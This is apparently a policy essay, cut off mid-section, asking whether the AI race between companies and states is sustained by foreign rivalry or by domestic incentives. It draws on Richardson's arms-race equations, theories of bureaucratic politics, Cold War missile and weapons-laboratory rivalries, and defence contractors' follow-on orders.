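# Organizational and industrial incentives that sustain AI racing without a foreign threat

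## Two explanations of arms races: rivals abroad and incentives at home

The artificial intelligence (AI) race is the competition to build and release the most capable AI systems. American politicians usually describe it as a contest with China. President Donald Trump told CNBC in July 2026 that whoever was number one would win the race and that the United States had a substantial lead (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026). When a reporter asked him in September whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026).

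The leading American companies compete with one another every day. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, shared a stage at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, asked about the "pecking order of the race". She briefly mentioned the Chinese company DeepSeek, but otherwise meant the order among American firms. A year earlier DeepMind had seemed to lag OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but now OpenAI had declared a "code red". Hassabis replied that he had always been confident DeepMind would return to the top of the public rankings of models.

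AI racing means that competitors develop or release AI faster than each would choose if the others also slowed down. The competitors can be states or companies, so there are two explanations. The foreign-rivalry explanation is that states race mainly because each reacts to what another builds. The domestic-incentives explanation is that a race continues mainly because organizations inside a country gain from it. The choice between these explanations predates AI. *Arms Races* (1980), an article in the British Journal of Political Science subtitled "External Security or Domestic Pressure?", pointed out that the best-known formal models all assumed the external-security explanation.

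### Rivals abroad

*The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) describes arms races as enduring rivalries between pairs of hostile powers that lead them to compete in acquiring military capability. In the action-reaction account, one government builds weapons, a second sees the build-up and responds, and the first responds in turn. Britain followed something close to a fixed rule of this kind before the First World War, when its policy was to keep a fleet as large as the next two navies combined.

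In this account, an arms race can happen without an aggressor. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic statement of the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also raid German coasts and cut Germany off from its colonies. When Germany built a strong fleet, British ministers saw it as a threat. No authority above states can enforce a promise to stop, so a government that would gladly stop if the other side did may still carry on. Jervis thought the dilemma came mostly from the fear of being exploited by holding back while the other side goes ahead.

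Kot's Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), applies the argument to AI. Because the same AI technology serves civilian and military purposes, a foreign government cannot easily tell a peaceful project from a threatening one, and this becomes harder the closer a country's companies are to its state and army. Kot argues that as Chinese policy tied private firms more tightly to national security, the US government moved from vetting individual buyers of advanced chips towards restricting exports to the whole country. This is good evidence of action and reaction in trade policy, but weaker evidence about why American companies release models when they do.

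The dilemma can also arise without a foreign state. In September 2026 Amodei said that the industry should slow development so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Public agreement is easy to give, but if they meant it, all three executives would prefer a slower pace and none wants to be the only one to slow down. One large difference from Jervis's navies is that companies in the same country have an authority above them.

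### Incentives at home

Some scholars reject the action-reaction account altogether. Smith cites the German peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, who in 1990 called it "at least highly dubious, if not completely false" after studying how particular weapons systems had come about. Senghaas thought that armaments policy followed its own internal imperatives and used the enemy mostly as a reference point. Jervis did not go nearly so far, but he allowed for domestic pressure. Where a military-industrial complex makes arms valuable in themselves, he wrote, even states content with the existing order will find cooperation especially hard. One of his footnotes quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, which ranks the outcomes if Britain builds, if Russia builds and if both build, but omits the possibility that neither builds.

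In the case of AI, five groups could supply such pressure:

- Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, win customers, staff and capital by being ahead of one another.
- Government agencies want missions and budgets, and the theory of bureaucratic politics treats government decisions as the result of their bargaining.
- Contractors, private companies that develop or make something for a government under contract, need the next order before the present one runs out.
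- Legislators vote the money and decide which rules to pass, and many of them speak of AI as Babin (2026), in *Trump sees the China threat*, does: the member of Congress calls it a race against China that calls for smart policy and not government control.
- Investors have paid for chips and data centres in the expectation of fast growth.

None of this implies bad faith. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reported support from both parties at a congressional hearing for keeping the American lead, and there is no reason to doubt that most of those present believed what they said. The two explanations are hard to separate because a person can fear China and also gain from that fear, so the same speech or budget request fits either one.

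### One equation with room for both

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, tried to describe the causes of war in equations. His model of an arms race gives one equation to each country. For the first country it is

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here x is the country's own level of arms, y is the rival's, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The term ky is the reaction to the rival, and a larger k means that each unit of the rival's arms adds more to dx/dt. The term −ax is fatigue, the slowing effect of the expense of arms the country already has. The term g is a constant push that does not depend on what the rival builds.

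The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* explain that Richardson's g stands for a grievance felt towards the other side, positive when a nation is dissatisfied and negative when it is content. Reading g as pressure from organizations at home, such as contractors, is a reinterpretation, but it fits the model well enough because, as Smith stresses, Richardson left his terms open. Even the term a can stand for exhaustion, for the speed at which a country approaches a level it wants, or for bureaucratic inertia. Under either reading of g, Richardson's model implies that if both sides' arms dropped to zero while g stayed positive, arms would start to grow again at the rate g.

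In a hypothetical example, a = 0.2, g = 10, k = 0.1, and the rival's arms stay at y = 100. Each year the reaction to the rival adds 10, the push from home adds another 10, and fatigue takes away a fifth of the country's own arms, x. Gains and losses balance at x = 100. Without the rival, the reaction term disappears and x settles at 50, half its earlier level, because the push from home remains.

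The trouble is that an observer does not get to see k and g. Suppose three countries each face a rival at 100, and each spends 100, for different reasons:

| What drives spending | k | g | Level with the rival | Five years after the rival vanishes | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction only | 0.2 | 0 | 100 | 37 | 0 |
| Reaction and domestic push | 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 68 | 50 |
| Domestic push only | 0 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

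As long as the rival stays at 100, all three countries follow the same equation, dx/dt = 20 − 0.2x, so no amount of data from those years could distinguish them.

Data on military spending do little to separate the two explanations. Richardson tested his model on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which together rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. With some simplifying assumptions, the points fell almost on a straight line, as the model required. But Smith notes that the same exponential growth could come from a military-industrial complex inside each country, with no reaction between them, or from both sides reacting to some third country. Later attempts to estimate the equations from longer runs of data have found only limited evidence that countries react to each other's spending in a stable way. India and Pakistan seemed to do so from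 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear. These results count against a simple version of the foreign-rivalry explanation, but they do not establish the domestic one, because most of the studies did not measure domestic pressure.

### The vanished-rival test

Removing the rival distinguishes the three countries in the table, so the useful question about any race is what would continue, and how fast, if the foreign rival disappeared.

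The question should include speed for two reasons. The first is that spending falls slowly. In the first row of the table, where there is no domestic push, spending is still at 67 two years after the rival has gone. A weapons budget that stays high for a year or two after an enemy collapses therefore proves little about domestic incentives, and the historical cases need about a decade of follow-up. The second reason is specific to AI. Development would certainly continue without China because people pay for the products, so continued development alone wouldn't show that companies were racing. The test has to ask whether companies would still move faster than they would choose if their competitors slowed too.

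Nobody can test whether AI companies would keep racing without a foreign rival, because the Chinese companies are still there. What people say when asked to slow down is a poor substitute. At Davos, Amodei said he wished the industry had the longer timeline that Hassabis expected. *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*, a press report of the panel, reports that he described Anthropic as "just one company" working in the existing environment and said that refusing to sell chips (to China, in his usual argument) was among the best ways to gain time. His remark about chips makes sense only if the foreign rival matters, whereas being just one company would be a problem either way.

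People in this debate tend to confuse three claims. The weakest is that domestic incentives exist, meaning only that g in the equation is above zero. A stronger claim is that these incentives are enough on their own to keep companies racing when y is zero. The strongest is that they outweigh foreign rivalry. In the worked example, the weakest claim is true, the middle one depends on whether 50 still counts as a race, and the strongest is false because domestic incentives and foreign rivalry each add 10 a year.

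The strongest claim is also hard to state precisely, because how much of an arms race is domestic depends on what the rival would do. The example held the rival's arms fixed. If the rival instead follows the same equation with the same numbers, both countries again settle at 100. Removing the rival still cuts the first country's spending by 50. Removing only the first country's domestic push cuts its spending by 67, because the rival then has less to react to and also spends less. The two cuts add up to 117, more than the 100 the country was spending, because some of what looks like foreign rivalry is the rival's reaction to pressure that began in the first country.

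Documents and budgets can show that an incentive exists, but showing that it is enough to sustain a programme requires cases where the programme continued after the threat faded. Kot reviewed the argument that technology companies push states into competitive AI policies. As of 2025, he found the evidence anecdotal and knew of no systematic test. He preferred the security dilemma as an explanation, partly because governments rarely decide on strategy without regard to one another. This is a fair objection to the claim that domestic incentives are enough to sustain a race, but not to the claim that they exist.

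### Why AI is a different case from nuclear weapons

Much of this theory was developed for weapons that only governments buy, such as warheads. Governments buy them because they have an enemy. If that enemy disappears, the manufacturer has to find another enemy or persuade the government to keep buying anyway.

AI companies are in a different position from missile makers because private firms lead the technology and sell it to civilians, who will want help with code and correspondence regardless of what China does. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that AI is not a weapon and that its development is largely a business competition among dozens of private actors, in which revenue and market share are the best measures of success. Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) compares the leading companies to a classic oligopoly competing for market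 share and calls it tempting but misleading to treat that competition as one between nations. On this view, domestic incentives could drive AI development far more than they drove missile building.

There is also a serious case that foreign rivalry drives the race. In *The Great AI Game*, an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) argues that the contest between the United States and China is winner-takes-all, and that the best models and the most compute (the chips and data centres that train and run them) are among the things that decide global dominance. Späth's examples show how close civilian AI products now are to military use. In February 2026 the Pentagon's Maven Smart System helped American planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. The system combined software from the contractor Palantir with Anthropic's Claude, which is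 also available to the public as a subscription chatbot.

A Chinese official who watches American firms outbid one another for chips and customers has grounds for alarm even if none of them is thinking about China. The official would react the same way to the buildup whether military planning or sales targets caused it.

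## How government agencies compete for missions and budgets

Government agencies are probably the most studied of the domestic groups that could sustain a race. In the 1960s, American political scientists began to ask why governments so often did things their leaders had not chosen. Their work, which drew many of its examples from weapons programmes, led to the theory of bureaucratic politics. If the theory is right, some of what looks like one country's reaction to another is the result of disputes within its own government, such as between its army and its air force.

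### Three ways to explain a government decision

*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) describes three models that people use to explain what governments do. Allison thought most people use the unitary-actor model without noticing. They treat a country as one person with goals, and explain an action by finding the goal that would make it sensible. In the organizational-routine model, government actions come from large organizations following established procedures, so the best guide to what an organization will do tomorrow is what it is doing today. In the bargaining model, the core of bureaucratic politics, officials with different jobs want different things, and the government's action is the result of the argument between them, which may be something none of them wanted.

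As an example of a territorial dispute between agencies, Allison describes a U-2 spy plane flight over Cuba. On 4 October 1962, a committee of American officials agreed to send a U-2 over the west of the island, where they suspected the Soviet Union was installing missiles. The Air Force and the CIA spent part of the next ten days arguing over whose pilots should fly, and the flight that found the missiles took place on 14 October. The Defense Department wanted a uniformed officer as pilot in case a missile brought the plane down. CIA officials thought that intelligence flights were their job and that their own U-2s were better at avoiding missiles. In the end, Air Force pilots flew the CIA's planes. Allison thought such delays were nearly inevitable, because many jobs don't clearly belong to one organization and "vigorous organizations are imperialistic".

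Stephen Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, re-examined the same episode and attributed only five of the ten days' delay to the quarrel, and the rest to engine failure and bad weather. His larger objection was that a president has more power than the other bargainers. The president appoints the heads of the big agencies, decides whose advice to hear and can enlarge or shrink an agency's job, so even what the agencies want depends partly on the White House. In Krasner's view, agencies make policy on their own only when the president is not paying attention, and blaming the bureaucracy gives elected leaders an excuse for their failures. He accepted that presidents struggle to control how agencies carry out a decision. For example, Kennedy ordered the Navy to pull its blockade line closer to Cuba, and Allison suggested that the ships did not move.

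Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, asked why a president would bargain with people he can dismiss. They thought he has to mainly when an agency has friends in Congress who can hurt him and he lacks enough support to offset them. Officials who know things he does not can also sway him, but they would do it more subtly, since open bargaining would alert him that something was wrong. They also pointed out that officials who argue may share a goal and disagree only about how to reach it. They complained that the bargaining model had so many variables that it was almost impossible to work out what any one of them did. Allison published a revised version of his book with Philip Zelikow in 1999, but Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, found that some of the conceptual problems remained.

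Krasner's objection is strongest for crises, when a president works on one problem all day. Weapons programmes run for many years, and presidents seldom look at them closely. Reynolds (2006), in *Defense Transformation*, a study for the US Army War College, argues that the Defense Secretary formally decides which weapons to fund, but the uniformed services steer the choice because neither Congress nor the White House has time to master the details. Politicians rarely cancel a weapon, and when they do it has usually been in development for 15 to 20 years. Monten and Bennett (2010), in *Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War*, found that even in a war, presidents were strongest in crises and in choosing among options, while bureaucratic politics best explained how mid-level officials behaved and how the options took shape. Agencies therefore probably have less influence on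 whether to race than on which programmes a president can choose from.

### The mission an agency regards as its essence

Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff, argued in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) that the dominant group in each agency has a view of the agency's essence, the missions and capabilities it exists to provide. For the Air Force of that period, the essence was flying combat aircraft, above all bombers that could reach the Soviet Union. For the Navy it was keeping combat ships at sea, and for the Army it was fighting on the ground. Officials fight hardest for money and authority that serve the essence, and against rivals who encroach on it. They are often indifferent to their agency's other work, and may even turn down a bigger budget if it comes with a job that would distract them.

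According to Allison, Air Force leaders in the 1960s wanted to avoid falling behind the Soviet Union, but they also wanted to avoid getting a smaller share of the military budget, having fewer pilots than expected, and losing missions to other services. Kennedy's first budget raised Air Force spending by about 4 per cent but cut the service's share of the total. Air Force leaders protested loudly, which puzzled civilians in the Defense Secretary's office.

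An agency can increase its share of the budget only if another agency's share shrinks. If the Air Force and the Navy each ask for more money to hold their share, and both succeed, both budgets grow but neither gains on the other. AI companies racing each other are in the same trap, which can continue without any new move from Moscow.

Sometimes the rivalry became public. In 1949 the Air Force was buying a large bomber, the B-36, and Navy officers feared that a strategy built on long-range bombing would leave little for aircraft carriers to do. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Revolt of the Admirals* describes how the argument over the bomber grew into a dispute over the Navy's missions. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the chief of naval operations, contradicted the Defense Secretary before Congress, and President Truman removed him from his post.

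Carl Builder, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued that institutional interests shape the American military services more than elected leaders or the geopolitical environment do, according to an essay in the Hamiltonian Journal. Rhodes (1994), in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, used statistics to test a related claim, that chiefs of naval operations favour their own branch of the Navy. The Navy has informal "unions" of aviators, submariners and surface-ship officers, and the chief belongs to one of them. By most accounts the chief has more say than anyone else over what the Navy buys. If the claim is right, aircraft should get a larger share of procurement money when an aviator is in charge.

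Rhodes examined the Navy's budgets for fiscal years 1956 to 1988, allowing for wars and the long-run trend, and found no such effect. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface officer, claimed to have corrected his predecessors' bias towards aviation. Aircraft received an average of 34.5 per cent of procurement money under Zumwalt and 35.5 per cent under the three chiefs before him, a difference well within chance. Rhodes concluded that ideas about what forces the country needs explain the Navy's purchases better than its leaders' interests do.

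This is a serious result because Rhodes picked a case where bureaucratic politics should have mattered most. President Johnson's papers, for example, contain no sign that he considered what the Navy as a whole should look like, so by Krasner's standard the admirals were free to decide. But Rhodes tested how the Navy divided its own money, not whether it fought the Air Force for missions or whether that fight raised total spending. An idea about what a navy is for is also fairly close to what Halperin called an essence.

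### How a new technology becomes several programmes

The existing division of work among agencies often does not settle which one should own a new technology. In the 1950s the Air Force, the Army and the Navy each had a claim to long-range missiles, which could count as pilotless bombers, long-range artillery or weapons for ships. Officials in each service had a reason to start their own programme, because a service that waited might lose the mission for good. Their superiors could choose one programme and offend the other services, or approve several. Once a programme existed, it had staff, contractors and supporters in Congress, and it went into the next year's budget as something to continue. Allison expected organizations to carry a programme well past the point where its costs outweighed its benefits.

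According to Hodgson's *Deciding to Buy* (2010), the Defense Secretary was more of a referee between the services than a decision-maker until a 1958 act gave the office control over how to divide money among them. Neil McElroy, the first secretary to hold this power, largely let the services keep setting their own priorities, but Robert McNamara used it. His 1962 planning and budgeting system tied each programme to a stated purpose and made officials compare the alternatives. The following year, General Thomas White, a former Air Force chief of staff, complained about the "pipe-smoking, tree-full-of-owls" civilians who now questioned what the services wanted.

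Parallel programmes are not always a sign of rivalry. Bendor and Hammond give an example from Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched missile, whose managers deliberately set several teams to work independently on the same key component. If each team has a probability p of finishing on time, and the teams' chances are independent, the probability that at least one of n teams succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

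If each team independently has a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75 per cent with two teams and 87.5 per cent with three. A government that badly needs a missile by a certain date may therefore be right to pay for two designs. Insurance against failure is a reason to start several programmes, but not to keep them all once one has worked, so keeping them all is a rough sign of rivalry.

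### The arithmetic of a growing budget

In 1966 Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky modeled routine budgeting with a formula. In their model, an agency requests a nearly constant multiple of last year's appropriation, and Congress grants a nearly constant fraction of the request. Random shocks account for the remaining variation.

Suppose an agency received $1,000 million last year. Its officials always ask for 10 per cent more than they last received, and Congress always grants 97 per cent of the request. This year they ask for $1,100 million and get $1,067 million. After ten years the budget is about $1,913 million, although nobody decided to nearly double it.

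This rule does not include a foreign rival, but a rival can still affect the result. Suppose a foreign crisis in the third year leads Congress to add $300 million. The next year's request starts from the higher figure, and the domestic budget routine carries the increase forward and enlarges it in every later year. In the tenth year the agency gets about $2,385 million, $472 million more than it would have had without the crisis, even if the crisis was over by the fourth year.

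Charles Ostrom (1977), in *Evaluating Alternative Foreign Policy Decision-Making Models*, tested a model of this type against an arms-race model like Richardson's by using each to forecast annual American defence spending from 1954 to 1973. Neither model was distinguishably more accurate than the other, and neither beat a naive forecast that used no theory. We would expect this from the worked example of the three countries, because the Soviet Union was a rival throughout the period.

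Allison's routine model roughly predicts that next year will look much like this year, as the naive forecast does. A steady foreign threat would produce the same pattern, so the forecast's success does not favor routine over threat. Routine also has limits at a finer level. When Rhodes added the previous year's aircraft share to his model of Navy procurement, it did not significantly help to predict the present year's share.

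### Thor, Jupiter and Polaris

In November 1955 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson approved two missiles with a range of about 1,500 miles. The Air Force got Thor, and the Army, with the Navy as a partner, got Jupiter, which Wernher von Braun's team developed in Alabama. The two missiles did much the same job and used nearly the same engine. The Eisenhower administration had good reason to pay for both, since its advisers feared the Soviet Union would have such missiles first and nobody knew which design would work.

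The partnership between the Army and the Navy lasted about a year. Navy officers disliked the idea of taking Jupiter's liquid fuel to sea, and in December 1956 the Navy left to build Polaris, a smaller solid-fuel missile that a submarine could launch from under water. In November 1956 Wilson had given the Air Force control of land-based missiles with ranges above 200 miles, but the Army kept developing Jupiter even though another service would operate it.

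Jupiter made its first successful long-range flight in May 1957, and Thor followed in September. If the second programme had only been insurance, this was the time to drop one of them. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October, and in November McElroy, who had just replaced Wilson, decided to put both missiles into production. Sputnik explains the hurry well, but it is a weaker explanation for buying two missiles that did the same thing. Still, an official who wanted as many missiles as quickly as possible might have run both production lines without any pressure from the services. Cancelling either missile would also have meant a fight with a service and its supporters in Congress at a particularly bad time, just after Sputnik.

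The United States deployed 60 Thors in Britain and 45 Jupiters in Italy and Turkey, and had withdrawn nearly all of them by the end of 1963. Submarines carrying Polaris, which began patrols in November 1960, were much harder to destroy. The Jupiter program had survived partly because of rivalry between the American services. Khrushchev objected to the Jupiters in Turkey, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove them as part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis.

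The United States would surely have built medium-range missiles without rivalry among the Army, Navy and Air Force, because the Soviet Union was building them. The rivalry plausibly added a redundant missile and a better one. A committee looking for the cheapest option in 1955 would not have chosen three services, but the Navy's wish for its own missile produced the one that stayed in use longest.

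### Los Alamos and Livermore

Until 1952, the Atomic Energy Commission's Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico was the only one designing American nuclear weapons. The physicist Edward Teller thought the laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. Teller left in 1951 and campaigned for a second laboratory. Bradbury opposed the idea, as did the commission's chief scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer. The advisers worried that a new laboratory would take scarce people away from Los Alamos.

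Teller won with help from outside the commission. Air Force officials took up the cause and considered paying for a laboratory themselves, and leading members of Congress's atomic energy committee also pressed for one. The commission gave way, and the new laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952. As Halperin's theory would predict, the commissioners accepted a programme their own advisers had argued against, partly to keep the Air Force out of a field that had been theirs alone.

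The foreign threat was real, since the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and without that test far fewer people would have listened to Teller. But the case for a second laboratory was that Los Alamos was too slow, and Los Alamos exploded the first full-scale hydrogen device on 1 November 1952, two months after Livermore opened. Livermore's first tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures, but the government kept both laboratories.

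From then on, each laboratory had a reason to work faster than it would have if both had slowed down. In 1956 Teller told the Navy's advisers that a far lighter warhead would be possible within a few years, and Livermore designed the warhead that made the Polaris missile practical. Competition between the laboratories helped the Navy compete with the Air Force. It also sped up the development of nuclear weapons, which anyone who shared Oppenheimer's doubts would have seen as a drawback.

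### American agencies and AI

American AI programmes have much of the same structure, with overlapping missions that mean several agencies could claim the same work, but documented disputes between agencies are harder to find.

Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, trace how American officials have tried to control military technology that private companies mostly invent. Officials first worked alongside the companies, then relied on light rules, then tried to build up expertise inside the state, and finally turned to strict rules. Some of the bodies created along the way outlasted these changes, including the research agency DARPA (founded in 1958) and the Defense Innovation Unit (2015). Johansen and Kruck find that the speed of technological change and competition between states explain the shifts better than domestic politics does.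 That counts against a purely domestic account, although they studied how officials control companies, not how agencies win budgets.

The Pentagon set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 and in 2022 merged it with other offices into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which handles some of the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies. The services kept their own programmes: the Army has an AI integration centre in Pittsburgh, and the Air Force funds an AI accelerator with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In August 2025 the Pentagon's leaders placed the central office under the department's head of research and engineering, one step further from the top. For fiscal 2026 the department requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a category that runs from drones to unmanned ships, so every service can seek a share.

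One dispute, over chatbots, did become public. In June 2024 the Air Force's research laboratory released a chatbot called NIPRGPT for use on the military's unclassified network. In April 2025 the Army blocked it from Army networks, citing concerns about data security, and steered its staff towards other tools. Data security may well have been the only reason, so this is modest evidence of rivalry, but it is a clear case of parallel programmes. In December 2025 the Pentagon's leaders launched a common service, GenAI.mil, starting with Google's Gemini model. This fits Krasner's argument, since duplication is easiest to end when senior leaders take an interest.

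The Energy Department's programme is better evidence of an agency pursuing a mission. The department oversees 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Livermore, and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. In July 2024, under President Biden, it proposed a large effort in AI for science and security. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to authorize $2.4 billion a year for five years, but it did not become law. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, ordering the same department to build an AI platform for science from its laboratories' computers and data. His order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, and the following month the department announced more than $320 million in related investments.

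Two presidents who agreed on little backed similar projects, so much of the push probably came from the Energy Department and its laboratories, though both administrations may simply have thought the projects were a good idea. There is no record of another agency competing with the department for this work. The National Science Foundation runs a related programme that gives researchers access to computing for AI, and the Energy Department has contributed computing time to it.

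The White House's August 2026 plan to vet frontier models involves the sort of mission that agencies have fought over before. At least three agencies have relevant experience. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, nuclear security staff at the Energy Department have examined models for dangerous nuclear knowledge, and the National Security Agency opened an AI Security Center in 2023. But this overlap shows only that a dispute is possible, and since 2024 a joint task force has brought these agencies together to test models. Better evidence of rivalry would be testimony, budget requests or internal memos in which officials of one agency argue that another should not have the job.

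In October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Choosing Clayton gives the intelligence agencies a stake in a subject that the Pentagon and the Energy Department also regard as theirs. But because Trump made the choice, it fits Krasner's account of presidential power at least as well as Halperin's account of agencies. The task force is two months old and has no budget history, so nobody can yet tell whether it will grow the way Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky described.

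Rivalry among agencies probably adds less to the AI race than it did to the missile race. In the 1950s the armed services paid for the missiles, and their programmes set the pace of the race. American technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure, and agencies mostly buy or adapt what the companies have already made. Without agency programmes, the companies would lose a customer but still have most of their reasons to move quickly. Agencies could have more influence over a decision to slow down. A president who wanted to limit the pace of AI would ask officials for options, and many of those with the expertise to write them now work in offices whose budgets depend on AI moving quickly.

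## How contractors keep programmes and spending going

Agencies buy most of their weapons from contractors. In the early 1970s the political scientist James Kurth asked how much of that buying came from the contractors' need for a next order. *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do* (Kurth, 1984), an essay that dates from 1973, compares four explanations:

- The strategic explanation is that the government buys weapons to meet a foreign threat.
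- The bureaucratic explanation is that weapons come out of rivalry among and within the armed services, as Thor and Jupiter partly did.
- The democratic explanation is that politicians buy weapons to win elections, or to avoid looking weak before one.
- The economic explanation is that weapons orders serve the companies that fill them, or the economy as a whole.

Kurth tested four explanations on the major decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations. Only the strategic explanation requires a foreign rival. Kurth developed his own version of the economic explanation in most detail.

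### The follow-on imperative

Kurth noticed that a small number of large aerospace plants built most American military aircraft and missiles. When a plant's major contract neared its end, the plant usually received another in time to keep the same engineers and workers employed. A new aircraft took about three years to develop, so the new contract had to come roughly three years before the old production line closed. The new product usually resembled the old one but performed better. A contract that replaces an expiring one in this way is called a follow-on contract, and Kurth called the pattern the follow-on imperative.

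| Plant | Line nearing its end | New order | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Dynamics, Fort Worth | B-58 bomber, ended 1962 | F-111 fighter-bomber, 1962 | Kennedy |
| Ling-Temco-Vought, Dallas | F-8 fighter, ended 1965 | A-7 attack aircraft, 1964 | Johnson |
| Lockheed, Marietta | C-141 transport, ended 1968 | C-5A transport, 1965 | Johnson |
| McDonnell Douglas, St Louis | F-4 fighter, ended 1979 | F-15 fighter, 1969 | Nixon |

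The missile plants followed much the same pattern. Boeing went from one version of the Minuteman to the next, and Lockheed went from Polaris to its successor, Poseidon. The St Louis plant fits the pattern less closely than the others, since it was still building F-4s ten years after it won the F-15 contract.

These matches are better at explaining which company got an order than why the government placed one. The Air Force wanted a very large transport in 1965, and Lockheed won the contract over two other bidders. If Boeing had won, Lockheed's plant in Georgia would have suffered, but the government would still have bought the transport. Lockheed may also have won partly because it had just built a jet transport and knew how to build another. Follow-on contracts add to an arms race only if the government buys something it would otherwise have skipped, or buys it sooner.

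The clearest cases are therefore those in which the military said it had enough. In the mid-2000s, two Pentagon reviews concluded that the Air Force needed no more than 180 C-17 transports. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Talent Continues Fight for C-17*, Senator Jim Talent of Missouri, where Boeing runs its defence business, gathered a bipartisan group that pressed for 222. The Air Force ended up with 223, although heavy use in Iraq and Afghanistan had strengthened the military case by then. The Abrams tank is a clearer example. The Army wanted to pause production, but Congress added money for tanks, which kept a plant in Lima, Ohio, running.

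Legislators usually defend such orders by saying that the country needs the plant even if it does not need the product. Davis (2014), a Marine Corps pilot, examined this argument for the Seawolf submarine in his thesis *Politics and Procurement*, along with the national-security argument for Abrams tanks and the claim that earmarks help small firms enter the market. He found all three unconvincing and thought the real purpose was to create jobs at home, though he blamed the system rather than the legislators' morals. The argument for keeping plants open does have some merit. Heritage Foundation's *Maintaining the Superiority of America's Defense Industrial Base* points out that skilled workers who leave shipbuilding or aerospace are hard to recruit back and expensive to replace. A government that expects to need submarines in ten years may reasonably buy one it does not need now to keep those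 workers.

A weapons programme can also continue because of how officials frame the choice. The Air Force decided to replace its Minuteman III missiles with the new Sentinel after a comparison in which extending the old missiles' lives cost nearly as much. But the Federation of American Scientists' *The Two-Hundred Billion Dollar Boondoggle* notes that the comparison assumed the country would keep the same number of missiles until 2075, a date not set by any pressing security need. The old missiles could serve for several more decades, but there are too few of them to maintain that number until 2075. In 2024 the Pentagon let Sentinel continue despite an 81 per cent cost increase.

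Kurth concluded that no single theory, including his own, covered the whole process. He had the most trouble explaining the decision to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile (MIRV), because new missiles would have kept Boeing and Lockheed busy whether they carried one warhead or several. Strategic and bureaucratic explanations seemed more plausible to him here, since planners worried about Soviet missile defences and the services wanted to hit more targets.

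### Bail-outs

Kurth's second pattern, the bail-out imperative, was that the government tends to help large contractors when they are in financial trouble. In 1961 General Dynamics lost more on its airliners than its shareholders' entire stake was worth. In November 1962 it won the F-111 contract, although the military evaluators had preferred Boeing's design. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said he chose the General Dynamics version because it would let the Air Force and the Navy share more parts, and a long Senate investigation did not prove that he had another motive.

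Congress rescued Lockheed more openly, guaranteeing $250 million in loans to the company in 1971. Lockheed was losing money on the C-5A and had run into trouble with a civilian airliner after the engine maker went bankrupt. The guarantee passed the Senate by one vote, so "imperative" may be too strong a word.

### Underbidding

A company can also keep a programme going by making it look cheap. In a hypothetical example, a company offers to develop an aircraft for $700 million when the work will cost $1,000 million. It wins the contract and loses $300 million. By then it is the only company with the designs, tools and trained staff, so the government negotiates production prices with it alone. If each aircraft costs $20 million to build and sells for $22 million, the company recovers its loss after selling 150, and an order for 400 gives it an overall profit of $500 million.

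Because the bid is low, officials and legislators approve a programme at $700 million that they might have refused at $1,000 million. The company then needs at least 150 sales, so it has a strong reason to fight cancellation, even if the enemy the aircraft was meant for is no longer a threat. Under federal purchasing rules, officials must guard against this practice, known as "buying-in."

Companies that bid low do not always recover their losses. Lockheed's bid for the C-5A was well below Boeing's, and the Air Force tried to prevent buying-in by putting development and the first production runs in one contract. Costs overran by about $2 billion, the Air Force bought roughly a third fewer planes than it had planned, and Lockheed accepted a loss of $200 million. Boeing won a fixed-price contract for an aerial tanker in 2011 and has lost more than $7 billion on it. In 2025, however, the Air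 Force said it would buy up to 75 more tankers from Boeing without a new competition.

### Production profits as prizes

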